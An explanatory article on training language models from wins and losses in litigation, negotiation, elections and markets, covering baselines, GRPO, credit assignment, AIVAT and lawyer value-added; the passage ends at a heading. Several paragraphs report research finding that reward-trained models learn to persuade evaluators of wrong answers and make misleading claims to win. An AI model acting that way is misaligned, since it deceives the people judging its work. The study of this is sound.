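# Training on Wins and Losses When the Result Depends on the Opponent and the Judge

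## What a win or a loss can tell a learner

Learning from results means changing the next attempt based on how the last one turned out. For example, a lawyer might drop an argument that lost, and a developer might train a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, to write more like the drafts that won. This is hard in litigation, negotiation, elections and markets because the result depends on the other side and on whoever decides, as well as on the work. A legal brief that wins before one judge can lose before another.

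In American immigration cases of 2025 and 2026, the result could depend on the judge. In mid-2025 the federal government began detaining people who had already been in the United States for some time without giving them a bond hearing, where a judge decides whether to release a detainee while the case continues. It relied on a statute about people "seeking admission". The detainees' lawyers replied that people already living in the country are not seeking admission. Every federal trial judge in Colorado who took up the question agreed with the detainees until April 15, 2026, when the chief judge, Daniel Domenico, sided with the government, according to The Gazette's *Colorado's chief federal judge breaks with colleagues*. Domenico wrote that there were "legitimate arguments on both sides". A lawyer who filed the same brief for two clients, changing only the names and dates, could have won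 before one of Domenico's colleagues and lost before Domenico.

Vladeck's *208. The Fifth Circuit Jumps the Immigration Detention Shark* quotes a count from early 2026 by the reporter Kyle Cheney, in which at least 360 judges nationwide had rejected the government's reading of the law and 27 had accepted it. Villagran's *ICE Says It Can Detain Immigrants as Long as It Wants* (2026) reports that by September more than 500 judges had ruled against the government in about 20,000 cases, and the federal appeals courts had split nine to two against it. One of the two courts that sided with the government is the Fifth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal trial judges in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, so the argument against the government's reading loses there however well a lawyer makes it. CBS News's *Supreme Court to hear dispute over Trump's mandatory detention policy* reports that the Supreme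 Court agreed on October 1 to hear the dispute. The Court may still decide that the argument behind all those wins was legally wrong.

A learner who saw only the two Colorado results would have to conclude that the brief is both good and bad, but one who also knew who the judges were would conclude very little about it.

### How a model learns from reward

Manning's textbook chapter *Reinforcement learning* describes training by reward as a loop. The model writes answers to a set of prompts, each answer gets a score, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. In this role the model is called the policy, which means the rule by which a learner chooses what to do or say. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), the policy took in a school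 mathematics problem and the lines of working so far, and produced the next line.

An outcome reward depends only on the final result. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had a model write two sales pitches for the same product and showed both to twenty simulated customers. They then trained the model to imitate only the pitch that the majority preferred. This method treats the whole winning pitch as good, including any sentence that put customers off. This kind of reward therefore gives little help with credit assignment, the problem of working out which of many actions contributed to a result. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes an outcome reward as "a single coarse signal" for a long chain of reasoning.

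Process-based supervision scores the steps of the work, regardless of the result. Uesato and colleagues asked people to mark the first line of a solution that contained a major mistake. The lines before it counted as correct, and that line and all later ones counted as incorrect. For a brief, this might mean checking whether each cited case exists, whether it supports the sentence that cites it, and whether the brief answers the other side's best point.

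An expert rating is a score for the quality of the work, given by a qualified person or a model standing in for one, often using a rubric (a written list of criteria). An experienced immigration lawyer could read the Colorado brief and give it eight out of ten without knowing which judge would get it. Another lawyer might give it five. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2024) points out that a legal filing has no single correct form and that reasonable people disagree about strategy.

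People are too slow to score every answer during training, so developers often train a second model to predict the score and use its predictions instead. This is a reward model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, collected people's rankings of model outputs and then trained a language model by reinforcement learning on that feedback. The commonest design, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives every answer a number $r$ and treats the chance that a judge prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ as

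$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training adjusts the numbers until the formula gives high probability to the choices people made. A reward model can also predict final results or the correctness of single steps, so you can't tell which kind of signal is being used just from knowing that there is a reward model.

### Who decides, and what counts as the result

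Here the decider is the judge, jury, voter, customer or counterparty whose choice settles the result. The decider varies a good deal across the four settings.

| Setting | Result | Adversary | Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litigation | Judgment, dismissal or settlement | The opposing party and its lawyers | Judge or jury; the parties themselves if they settle |
| Negotiation | Terms of a deal, or no deal | The counterparty | The same counterparty |
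| Elections | Victory or share of the vote | Rival candidates | Voters |
| Markets, selling to customers | Sales, price or market share | Rival sellers | Customers |
| Markets, trading against investors | Return compared with the market's | Whoever takes the other side of the trade | No single person; later prices settle it |

Even in court, "win" and "loss" leave out a lot. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi et al., 2026) sorted 102,721 American civil cases by outcome. Plaintiffs lost 44%, won 22% and settled 34%. The losses include dismissals on procedural grounds, which may have nothing to do with the claim's merits. A settlement for a tenth of the sum demanded is counted the same as one for nearly all of it. Anyone training on these results has to decide first how to value a settlement, which requires an estimate of what the claim was worth.

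In a negotiation, the opponent also decides the outcome, so the policy has to persuade someone whose interests partly conflict with its own. The terms also depend on what each side can fall back on if talks fail. An election gives only one result for a whole campaign of speeches, advertisements and events, which makes credit assignment extremely hard.

Selling and investing need to be treated separately. A seller has to persuade customers, and a better pitch can sell more of the same product. An investor who buys shares from another investor usually has nobody to persuade, and the trade makes money if the price later rises, regardless of how well the buyer argued for it. Investment returns are therefore mostly free of a problem found in the other settings, the gap between what persuades and what is right, but luck still affects them a lot.

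### A simple model of a contest

Write $s_{\text{own}}$ for the learner's skill and $s_{\text{opp}}$ for the opponent's. Let $m$ stand for the merits of the case (positive when the facts and the law favour the learner) and $d$ for the decider's leaning. Then

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(s_{\text{own}} - s_{\text{opp}} + m + d).$$

This is the reward-model formula with two extra terms. Both formulas come from the Bradley–Terry model, whose history Hamilton, Tawn and Firth trace in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023). Ernst Zermelo introduced the model in 1928 to rate chess players, Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and statisticians have since added terms for other factors, including the particular judge. *Data-Driven Law Firm Rankings to Reduce Information Asymmetry in Legal Disputes* (Mojon, Mahari and Lera, 2024) fits a version to real lawsuits, with an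 advantage for the defendant that varies by type of case.

One argument for this curve, which Hamilton and colleagues credit to I. J. Good, starts from odds. If A is a 2-to-1 favourite against B, and B is a 3-to-1 favourite against C, it seems natural that A should be a 6-to-1 favourite against C. If odds multiply in this way, their logarithms add, so the log-odds of any contest must be the difference between the two contestants' strengths. Other curves would also work, and a popular one based on the normal distribution usually gives very similar results.

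Suppose a lawyer with a skill score of 1 files the same brief against two different opponents, each time with balanced merits and a neutral judge, so that $m = d = 0$. Against an opponent who scores 0, the lawyer leads by 1 and wins with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. Against an opponent who scores 2, the lawyer trails by 1 and wins about 27% of the time.

A judge's leaning can affect the result more than a lawyer's skill does. When two lawyers are equally skilled, a judge with a leaning of 3 finds for the favoured side 95% of the time. If one lawyer then improves by a point, their chance of winning rises from 50% to 73% before a neutral judge, but only from 95% to 98% before a judge who favours them by 3, and from 5% to 12% before one who favours their opponent by 3. A learner therefore finds out most about its own work from contests that either side could have won.

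The model gives each lawyer a single number across all kinds of cases, and it cannot represent an advocate who reliably beats one opponent's style and loses to another's. It also leaves out settlement. The result depends only on the sum of the four terms, which makes it hard for a learner to separate them. A 73% record fits a strong lawyer with average cases and an average lawyer with strong cases equally well.

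### Noise, confounding and the wrong target

People who distrust training on results tend to conflate three complaints: that results are noisy, that they are confounded, and that they measure persuasiveness when we wanted to measure soundness. Separating these complaints is useful because a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Noise is the part of the result that is due to chance. Our lawyer with a lead of 1 loses 27% of the time without doing anything wrong, and a learner who reacts to each loss will abandon good arguments. But chance errors cancel over many contests, so the win rate over a hundred such contests will usually fall within nine percentage points of 73%. It also helps to use a baseline, which is the result expected in a given contest. The training algorithm subtracts the baseline from the actual result before it updates the policy. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, a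 win that had a 73% chance counts as 0.27 and a win that had a 27% chance counts as 0.73, so beating a stronger opponent counts for more.

Using only the record available before a case ended, Lera and colleagues correctly forecast whether it would end in a win, loss or settlement 61% of the time, compared with 45% for always guessing settlement. In the hardest cases, extra information about the facts, the judge and the lawyers did not improve the forecast. The remaining uncertainty may not all be chance, since the parties know things that never enter the record, but a learner that has only the record must treat it all as chance.

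Collecting more results does not remove confounding. Suppose two lawyers of equal skill face equal opponents, but one takes only strong cases ($m = 1$) and the other only weak ones ($m = -1$). Their win rates will settle at 73% and 27%, and the false difference in skill will look more convincing as their records grow. The merits are a confounder here, meaning that they affect both which contests a learner enters and how those contests end, so their effect can be mistaken for skill. A model trained on old detention briefs could make the same mistake. Texas briefs lose because of the Fifth Circuit, but the model might learn to avoid phrases that Texas lawyers often use.

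Whether a judge's leaning is noise or a confounder depends on how cases reach the learner. If a developer assigns cases at random and the policy drafts a brief for each one, the leaning is unrelated to the policy's choices and only adds noise. If the policy or its client can pick the court, the leaning becomes a confounder. Parties do influence which cases a court decides, for instance by settling. In a classic account by George Priest and Benjamin Klein, which Lera and colleagues discuss, the disputes that go to trial are mostly the close ones, so a record of trials is a skewed sample of a lawyer's work. The usual remedy is to estimate value-added, which is how much one person changes results compared with others given similar cases. Random assignment of cases is better, where it exists.

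A learner with millions of contests, assigned at random and with every opponent's strength known, would have an excellent measure of skill at winning. But nothing in the formula ties that skill to being right. A lawyer with a lead of 2 and a weak case ($m = -1$) wins 73% of the time, as often as a lawyer with a lead of 1 and a balanced case.

*A Bayesian Model of the Litigation Game* (2015) treats a trial as an imperfect test that sometimes holds a blameless defendant liable and sometimes clears one who did wrong. When plaintiffs' lawyers become more persuasive, plaintiffs win more often, but each win is weaker evidence of a sound claim. In an invented example, half of all defendants did wrong, and courts find against 80% of those and 20% of the others, so 80% of winning plaintiffs deserved to win. If every plaintiff then gets a better lawyer, who adds 1.5 to the log-odds of winning, the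 two rates rise to about 95% and 53%, and only 64% of winning plaintiffs deserved to win.

From a client's point of view, an advocate's job is to win, so a law firm that wants a tool for winning cases may have no complaint about winning as the training target. Winning and being right also go together to some extent, because an opponent and a trained judge catch many bad arguments. The connection is strongest where differences in merits are large compared with differences in skill, and it weakens as the gap in skill grows.

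That is why the wrong target matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. The outcome reward in Uesato and colleagues' mathematics problems depends on matching an answer key, but in a contest it depends on the decider's choice, and usually there is no key. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compares the two kinds of reward on question-answering and programming tasks that did have a key. When only correct answers were rewarded, correctness rose while human approval rose slightly or fell. Training on human approval raised approval far more, but evaluators also accepted wrong answers more often; the models had learned to "persuade evaluators even when they are wrong". The human check on the correctness-trained models covered only 160 questions, so the exact sizes of these effects should be treated with some caution. El and Zou report a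 related pattern in simulated sales and elections, where training to win increased misleading claims in most cases.

Noise and confounding slow training or teach the policy the wrong lessons, but a developer who looks carefully at the data has some chance of noticing. It is harder to notice when a policy learns to win unsound cases, because the reward rises just as it would if training were succeeding. Expert ratings have the same problem, since the policy can learn to persuade the expert too. Scoring single steps reduces the problem, at least where the steps are easy to check. For example, a reader can check whether a cited case exists much more easily than whether a whole brief is right.

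## The mathematics of chance, opponents and credit for single moves

Most algorithms that train language models on rewards use some version of the policy gradient, a rule for adjusting the model after each attempt. Suppose the policy reads a case file $x$ and writes a brief $a$. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's internal numbers, $\pi_\theta(a\mid x)$ for the probability that the model writes that brief, and $R$ for the result, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, state the rule for a batch of games. For a single contest, it moves $\theta$ a small step along

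$$\hat g = (R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid x).$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction that makes this brief more likely. The update makes the brief more likely if the result is above the baseline $b$ and less likely if it is below.

Noise causes variance, which means that single updates scatter around the right direction. Confounding can bias the updates so that even their average is wrong, and running more contests will not remove that error.

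### Why a lottery of opponents adds no bias

Let $z$ stand for the opponent and the decider together, and suppose a lottery picks them with probabilities $p(z)$ that have nothing to do with the brief. Write $w(a,z)$ for the chance that brief $a$ wins against $z$. Leaving out the baseline for now, the average update is

$$\sum_z p(z)\sum_a \pi_\theta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\; w(a,z)=\sum_z p(z)\sum_a \nabla_\theta\pi_\theta\; w(a,z)=\nabla_\theta\sum_z p(z)\sum_a \pi_\theta\, w(a,z).$$

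The first step uses $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi$. The second takes $\nabla_\theta$ outside the sums, which is allowed because neither $p(z)$ nor $w(a,z)$ depends on $\theta$. The right-hand side is the gradient of the overall chance of winning. Hostile judges and strong opponents therefore distort individual updates, but on average the updates still point towards winning more often against the whole pool.

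The baseline can depend on the opponent and the judge without changing this. For any $b(x,z)$,

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\; b(x,z)=b(x,z)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta=b(x,z)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0,$$

since the probabilities of all possible briefs add up to 1 whatever $\theta$ is. Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments*, prove the general version, in which the baseline may even use information that arrives after the learner has acted. They tried it on a program that sends computing jobs to one of two servers, where a burst of large jobs can make a good choice look bad. A baseline that took the actual sequence of jobs into account cut the variance of the updates fiftyfold, and the trained program scored 33% higher in testing.

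*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who plays football badly with children she has never met. Her team wins because a teammate, Megan, turns out to be excellent. If the baseline, the expected chance of winning, is 50%, the win reinforces all of Alice's mistakes. Once Alice takes Megan's skill into account, the baseline rises to nearly 100%, so the win barely changes how she plays.

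### How many contests it takes

Suppose a developer wants to tell a policy that wins 52% of its contests from one that wins 50%. By the usual convention, the test should raise a false alarm only 5% of the time when the two are equal and should detect the real difference 80% of the time. These demands correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, so each version needs

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.50\times0.50+0.52\times0.48)}{0.02^2}\approx 9{,}800$$

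contests. That is far more than any lawyer tries in a career. A difference of ten points would take fewer than 400.

Knowing the opponent and the judge removes only part of the variance in the result. Suppose the two together set the chance of winning at either 20% or 80%, equally often. The overall win rate is then 50%, and the variance of the result is $0.5\times0.5=0.25$. The draw of opponent and judge accounts for $(0.8-0.5)^2=0.09$ of this. The other $0.8\times0.2=0.16$ remains even when both are known perfectly, because an 80% favourite still loses one contest in five. A perfect baseline therefore removes 36% of the variance, which reduces the number of contests needed from 9,800 to about 6,300.

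Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the better version keeps its two-point lead in lopsided contests. Under the contest formula given earlier, an improvement that raises a 50% chance to 52% raises a 20% chance to about 21.3% and an 80% chance to about 81.2%. Detecting this smaller gap takes about 15,000 contests per version, even with the perfect baseline. A developer who can choose would do better with balanced contests, even without information about the judge.

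In *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, Jerdee and Newman (2023) add pure luck to the same formula. With probability $\alpha$ a coin toss settles the contest, and otherwise skill counts as before. If $\alpha$ is one half, a two-point lead shrinks to one point, and the developer needs four times as many contests to detect it. They found little evidence of such luck in most of the sports and games they studied, but they did not study lawsuits.

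### Treating the verdict as a noisy reward

A developer who wants sound arguments rather than wins could treat the verdict as an error-prone measure of soundness and correct for the errors. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) reviews methods that correct for such errors by transforming the reward so that false positives and false negatives no longer bias the updates.

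In the invented courts from earlier, 80% of sound claims and 20% of unsound ones win. Replacing the result $R$ with $(R-0.2)/(0.8-0.2)$ makes a win count for 1.33 and a loss for −0.33. On average, a sound claim then earns $0.8\times1.33-0.2\times0.33=1$ and an unsound one earns 0, so the policy has nothing to gain from making an unsound claim.

Persuasive advocacy, however, changes the error rates. When every plaintiff in that example got a better lawyer, the two rates rose to 95% and 53%. The same correction would then give an average reward of 1.25 for a sound claim and 0.55 for an unsound one, so a policy could raise its reward by making bad claims persuasive. Keeping the correction accurate would require repeatedly measuring the error rates on cases with known answers, but no automatic test shows whether a plaintiff deserved to win. In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), the researchers could set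 the error rates themselves because they trained on 10,239 programming problems, where automatic tests show whether a program works.

### When the learner influences whom it faces

The proof that baselines are harmless relied on a lottery that ignores what the learner does. Suppose instead that the policy opens each case with a blunt letter or a polite one, half the time each, and that a blunt letter always provokes the other side into hiring a top firm. The chances of winning are:

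| Opening letter | Against an ordinary firm | Against a top firm |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 60% | 30% |
| Polite | 50% | 20% |

The blunt letter does better than the polite one against either firm. But it always leads to facing a top firm, so blunt letters win 30% of cases and polite ones win 50%.

A developer who corrects for the strength of the opponent will now train the policy in the wrong direction. The baseline, averaged over the two letters, is 55% against an ordinary firm and 25% against a top one. Blunt letters score $30-25=+5$ points and polite ones $50-55=-5$, so the policy becomes blunter and wins less. A plain baseline of 40%, the policy's overall win rate, gives blunt letters −10 and polite ones +10, which correctly favors the polite letters. The baseline should include only those facts about the opponent that the policy could not have affected.

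Mesnard and colleagues derive a correction for baselines that break this rule. It multiplies the baseline by the action's probability before the learner knew the opponent, divided by its probability afterwards. The correction works only if every action remains possible once the opponent is known. It fails here because a top firm on the other side means the letter was certainly blunt.

With the plain baseline, the policy learns to win in any way it can, including by influencing opponents or choosing a friendly court, and it may never write a better brief.

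### Opponents that adapt

Opponents can also change over time. The other side's lawyers may read the policy's earlier briefs and prepare for them. Each update still points, on average, towards beating the current opponents, but they may have changed by the next round.

In self-play, where a model trains against copies of itself, this happens by design. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way on tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. Its win rate against a version of itself from 16 steps earlier stayed between 50% and 53%, while its scores on separate reasoning tests rose. When they trained against a fixed Gemini model instead, the win rate climbed from 0% to 62.5%, but the reasoning scores improved less. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to exploit that opponent's habits. Because win rate can stay flat while a model improves,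 or rise through a trick that works on one opponent, it helps to test against a held-out opponent that the model never met in training.

A single strong opponent isn't enough to expose a strategy's weaknesses. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of rock-paper-scissors. Against someone who picks at random, every strategy breaks even, including always playing rock. Only an opponent who notices the pattern and adapts would expose the weakness.

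Self-play also needs a baseline for each role, because many games favour the player who moves first. Liu and colleagues use a separate running average as the baseline for each role in each game. Without these averages, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its score on general reasoning fell from 44% to 40%. With them, the score rose from 40% to 47%. Plaintiffs and defendants would presumably need separate baselines for the same reason.

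A running average works only if the same situation keeps coming back. Li and colleagues trained on hundreds of variants of games, most of which came up only a few times, so they combined each variant's own results with a prediction from similar variants:

$$b=\frac{K\bar y+\kappa m}{K+\kappa}.$$

Here $\bar y$ is the average of the $K$ other results for this variant and role, $m$ is the prediction, and $\kappa$, set to 4 in the experiments, controls how much weight the prediction gets. If the policy had won three of four cases before a judge, and the prediction based on similar judges was 45%, the baseline would be 60%. After forty cases, the judge's own record would count ten times as much as the prediction. Litigation looks more like this setting than like tic-tac-toe, since a learner would meet most judges and opponents only a few times. In the experiments, self-play with this baseline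 raised the average score on 13 reasoning benchmarks from 62.5 to 64.9 and outperformed self-play with the running averages from SPIRAL.

### Replaying the same case

A developer who can run the same case many times needs no estimate of the judge at all. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced this approach under the name group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. Older methods train a critic, a second model that predicts how well the policy will do. In GRPO, the policy instead writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, and the group supplies the baseline. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the score of answer $i$, called its advantage, as

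$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If eight drafts of a brief go before the same friendly judge against the same opponent and six win, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each winner gets +0.58 and each loser −1.73. If a hostile judge accepts only two of the eight, each winner gets +1.73 and each loser −0.58. The judge's leaning cancels out because every draft faced the same judge. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, chose GRPO for negotiation on these grounds, because the terms of a deal depend heavily on the particular case.

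However, Lambert notes that GRPO usually needs many more answers per prompt than other methods. It also learns nothing from the results when all the answers in a group get the same reward. If a judge accepts 5% of briefs, about two-thirds of groups of eight drafts will contain no winner. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025) avoids this problem by replacing the group with a running estimate of the expected reward, so it needs only one answer per prompt.

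Careless grouping can erase the reward signal. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) proves that in zero-sum games, if a developer scores the same output in both roles and puts both scores in one group, each $+r$ cancels a $-r$ and the reward contributes exactly zero to the update.

A real trial cannot supply a group of attempts at the same case. The court gives one judgment, and a final judgment generally bars the parties from bringing the same claim again. Even if the law allowed eight attempts, the judge would remember the first, and the other side would be prepared for the argument. Eight similar cases are no substitute, because differences in their merits would affect the comparison. Simulated judges can hear the same case any number of times, but a policy trained on their judgments learns what persuades them.

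### Credit for single moves

GRPO gives every word of an answer the same credit. That may be tolerable for one brief, but a lawsuit involves dozens of decisions over months. *ProCAP* (2026) points out that when AI agents work through long tasks in many turns, equal credit punishes the useful turns in a failed attempt.

Pernot and Retault (2026) show in *Drowning in Routine* that the damage depends more on how many of the turns matter than on length alone. They call a turn routine if every available choice leads to the same distribution of results, such as a choice between two equally good meeting dates in a lawsuit. Routine turns contribute nothing to the average update, but each one adds noise because whole-case credit still rewards or punishes whatever happened there. If a case grows four times as long with the same number of decisive moves, the signal-to-noise ratio of whole-case training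 falls by about half, and training needs about four times as many cases to compensate. In a simulated environment built to match their assumptions, the predicted scaling explained 99.9% of the variation.

The alternative is to estimate the chance of winning after every move and credit each move with the change. Suppose a case starts at 50%. A good deposition (questioning a witness under oath before trial) raises the chance to 65%, a clumsy cross-examination cuts it to 40%, and the jury then finds for the client, which brings it to 100%. The deposition gets +15 points, the cross-examination gets −25, and the last +60 comes from the jury's decision. These add up to +50, the difference between the starting estimate and the result. Whole-case training would have given both the deposition and the clumsy cross-examination +50.

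The estimates are hard to get. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) finds that recent methods often depend on situations that recur across attempts, on learned estimators or on outside judges. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the GRPO score for the whole attempt and adds credit only within stretches it identifies as pivotal. Pernot and Retault warn that errors in the estimates can cancel the benefit, and that whole-attempt credit remains competitive when most turns matter.

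*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) tests whether an algorithm can tell skill from luck. An agent makes 100 choices. The first commits it either to a skill branch, where the last choice decides the reward, or to a luck branch, where a coin toss near the start decides it. The skill branch gives about twice the reward, but algorithms that cannot carry credit back over 100 steps end up choosing the luck branch. The paper's method compares what happened with what would have happened under a different choice and the same random events. With heavy noise added, this method beat all the others, because the noise was the same in both cases and cancelled out.

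Such comparisons are easy in a simulator. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, proves that they measure a move's effect without bias if the experimenter restores the exact situation before the move and continues from there under the same conditions. Giving a model the transcript up to that point does not guarantee an exact restoration, because the transcript may leave out something that mattered.

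Zhang also shows that written records alone may not reveal even whether a move helped or hurt. In a courtroom version of the proof, a lawyer can tell patient judges from impatient ones by a look that no transcript records. The lawyer files long briefs before the patient judges and short briefs before the impatient ones, and always wins. The same records would result whether long briefs win before every judge and short ones lose before patient judges, or short briefs win before every judge and long ones lose before impatient judges. Switching to long briefs everywhere would be safe if the first explanation were true, but would lose half the cases if the second were. Training an algorithm on more old case files would not solve this problem.

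### Subtracting luck in poker

Poker researchers have gone furthest in separating skill from luck, because luck can obscure even a large difference in skill. In 2015 four professionals beat the program Claudico over 80,000 hands by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is a forced bet used as the unit of measurement). Players consider that margin huge, but it was barely statistically significant. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that extracts much more information about skill from each hand.

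The method adds a correction for each chance event. Let $u(a)$ be an estimate of what the player's position is worth after outcome $a$, and let $o$ be the outcome that occurred. The correction, in its simplest form, is

$$\mathbb{E}_a[u(a)]-u(o),$$

the average value before the card falls minus the value after it. Suppose a good card, which comes half the time, makes a position worth 10 chips, and a bad card makes it worth −6. The average is 2. If the good card comes, the method subtracts 8 chips from the player's result, and if the bad card comes, it adds 8.

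The correction averages zero, so it cannot favour either player. This holds even if the estimates $u$ are poor, because the same estimates appear in both terms. Poor estimates just remove less of the luck. But the probabilities must be right. If the good card actually comes 60% of the time, the true average is 3.6, and a method that assumes an average of 2 subtracts 1.6 chips too many from the player's result on every hand.

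AIVAT corrects for luck in a player's own choices in the same way, if the evaluator knows the exact probabilities behind them. Good poker players randomise, for instance by bluffing with some hands some of the time, and a bluff may come at a lucky moment. The method also averages over the other private cards the player might have held. The opponent cannot see the player's cards and would have acted the same way whichever cards the player held, so one hand of poker yields information about many.

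In tests on two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, AIVAT cut the standard deviation from about 26 chips per hand to about 8. The number of hands needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, so AIVAT needs about a tenth as many hands.

In 2026, researchers began to use the method on language models. Provost and colleagues had each model play 5,000 hands against a superhuman poker program. In March, GPT-5.3 had the best result, losing 16 ± 3 big blinds per 100 hands, while the much older GPT-4 lost 136. In May, *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) gave GPT-5.5 detailed guidance written by poker experts, which cut its losses against the same program from 13.2 ± 2.5 to 5.7 ± 2.1 big blinds per 100 hands. Raw chip counts would have had margins about three times as wide, too wide to distinguish the improvement from chance.

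### What courts and elections lack

Schmid (2021) points out in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* that AIVAT can evaluate any game, not only poker. But lawsuits and elections lack the information that the rules of a game provide.

To correct for a player's own choices, the evaluator needs the probability of every action the player might have taken. No human lawyer or candidate could write these probabilities down. A language model assigns a probability to every word, but an action such as "offer to settle" can be worded in countless ways, and its probability is spread across all of them. Someone would also have to put a value on each alternative.

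Averaging over hidden cards also fails in lawsuits and elections. It works in card games because the opponent's behaviour could not have depended on those cards. In American civil cases, the parties exchange much of their evidence before trial, so a lawyer with different documents would have faced different arguments. In an election, rivals respond to almost everything a campaign does in public.

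Nobody knows the probability of chance events such as a witness forgetting a date or a recession beginning in October, and a wrong guess biases the result, as it did with the cards.

A court that assigns judges at random is an exception, because the odds of getting each judge are known. If a case is equally likely to go to a judge who gives it an 80% chance of winning or to one who gives it a 20% chance, an evaluator can subtract 0.3 from the result if the first judge hears it and add 0.3 if the second does. This removes 0.09 of variance, as in the earlier example, or 36% of the total, if the two chances differ only because of the judge. In poker, AIVAT removes about 90% of the variance.

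## Courts that assign lawyers and judges at random

Some courts assign both the defence lawyer and the judge at random. In the contest formula, random assignment gives every lawyer the same average mix of merits, opponents and judges, so a lasting difference between two lawyers' results must come from the lawyers. Abrams and Yoon (2007), in *The Luck of the Draw*, compare this to baseball, where a hitter's result in one game depends on the pitcher and the ballpark, but all hitters face much the same pitching over a season. Rankings built from ordinary win-loss records can't rule out other causes, because clients and lawyers choose each other.

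Random assignment of lawyers is rare. Abrams and Yoon contacted more than fifty public defender offices, whose salaried lawyers represent people who can't afford one, and the overwhelming majority assigned cases non-randomly. The Las Vegas office was an exception because of a scandal. An inexperienced public defender had represented Roberto Miranda, who spent years under a death sentence before the Nevada Supreme Court overturned his conviction. He sued, the county commissioned a critical review, and random assignment was one of the reforms that followed. Supervisors scheduled lawyers for hearing dates months ahead, and the court filled those dates as cases came in, so supervisors chose the lawyer without knowing the defendant or the charge.

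### How much lawyers differ

Abrams and Yoon followed 76 Las Vegas public defenders through 11,866 felony cases that opened between 2003 and 2005. Overall, 39% of defendants went to jail or prison. The rate was 14 percentage points lower for clients of a lawyer at the 90th percentile than for clients of one at the 10th.

Some of that gap is luck. The lawyers had only about 156 cases each, so even 76 equally good lawyers would show a gap of about 10 points between those percentiles. The squares of independent sources of spread add up, so the real gap is roughly $\sqrt{14^2-10^2}$, or about 10 points. For sentence length, the article gives two figures for the same gap, 1.2 months in the introduction and 5.8 in the results. Only the second fits the article's statement that the gap equals 82% of the average sentence.

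Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh (2026), in *Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System*, use a method that removes the effect of luck. They studied Travis County, Texas, which includes Austin. The county assigns most misdemeanour defendants who need a lawyer the next eligible one on a rotating list. The data cover 180 private lawyers and 20,895 charges from 2013 to 2022. The study counts a dismissal or an acquittal as success.

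They estimate value-added in three steps. A regression first predicts each result from the type of charge, the defendant's age, sex and record, and the court and month. If a charge had a 60% chance of dismissal and the court dismissed it, the lawyer gets +0.4, just as with the baselines described earlier. The researchers then average each lawyer's scores, leaving out the month they want to explain, so that a case never counts as evidence about its own lawyer. Finally, they multiply the average by

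$$\lambda=\frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2+\sigma_\epsilon^2/N},$$

where $\sigma_u^2$ is the variance between lawyers, $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ the variance between one lawyer's cases, and $N$ the number of cases. This pulls uncertain estimates towards the average. Suppose lawyers' true effects have a standard deviation of 3 points and about half of all charges end in dismissal, so that $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ is about 0.25. A lawyer who is 10 points above average over 100 cases then gets credit for only 2.6 points. The same record over 1,000 cases would earn 7.8.

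In Travis County, a lawyer one standard deviation above average adds 2.4 percentage points to a dismissal rate of 52.8%. The gap between lawyers at the 10th and 90th percentiles is 6 points. The true spread is probably a little wider, because shrinking the estimates narrows the differences between them.

Measuring how much lawyers differ is much easier than ranking them. By the rule used earlier for comparing two policies, telling a lawyer with a 2.4-point advantage from an average one would take about 6,800 cases for each, but the lawyers in Travis County averaged 116 charges in ten years. The researchers can estimate the spread because they have 180 lawyers and know how much spread chance alone would produce. For most individual lawyers, though, the data leave considerable doubt about whether they are above or below average.

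A single score may also hide differences in how much a lawyer helps different groups of defendants. Lawyers who raised dismissals by 10 points for Black defendants raised them by only 0.6 points for White defendants. Noise in the two estimates would weaken the link between them even if the underlying skills were identical, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about treating skill as one number.

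### Public defenders against appointed lawyers

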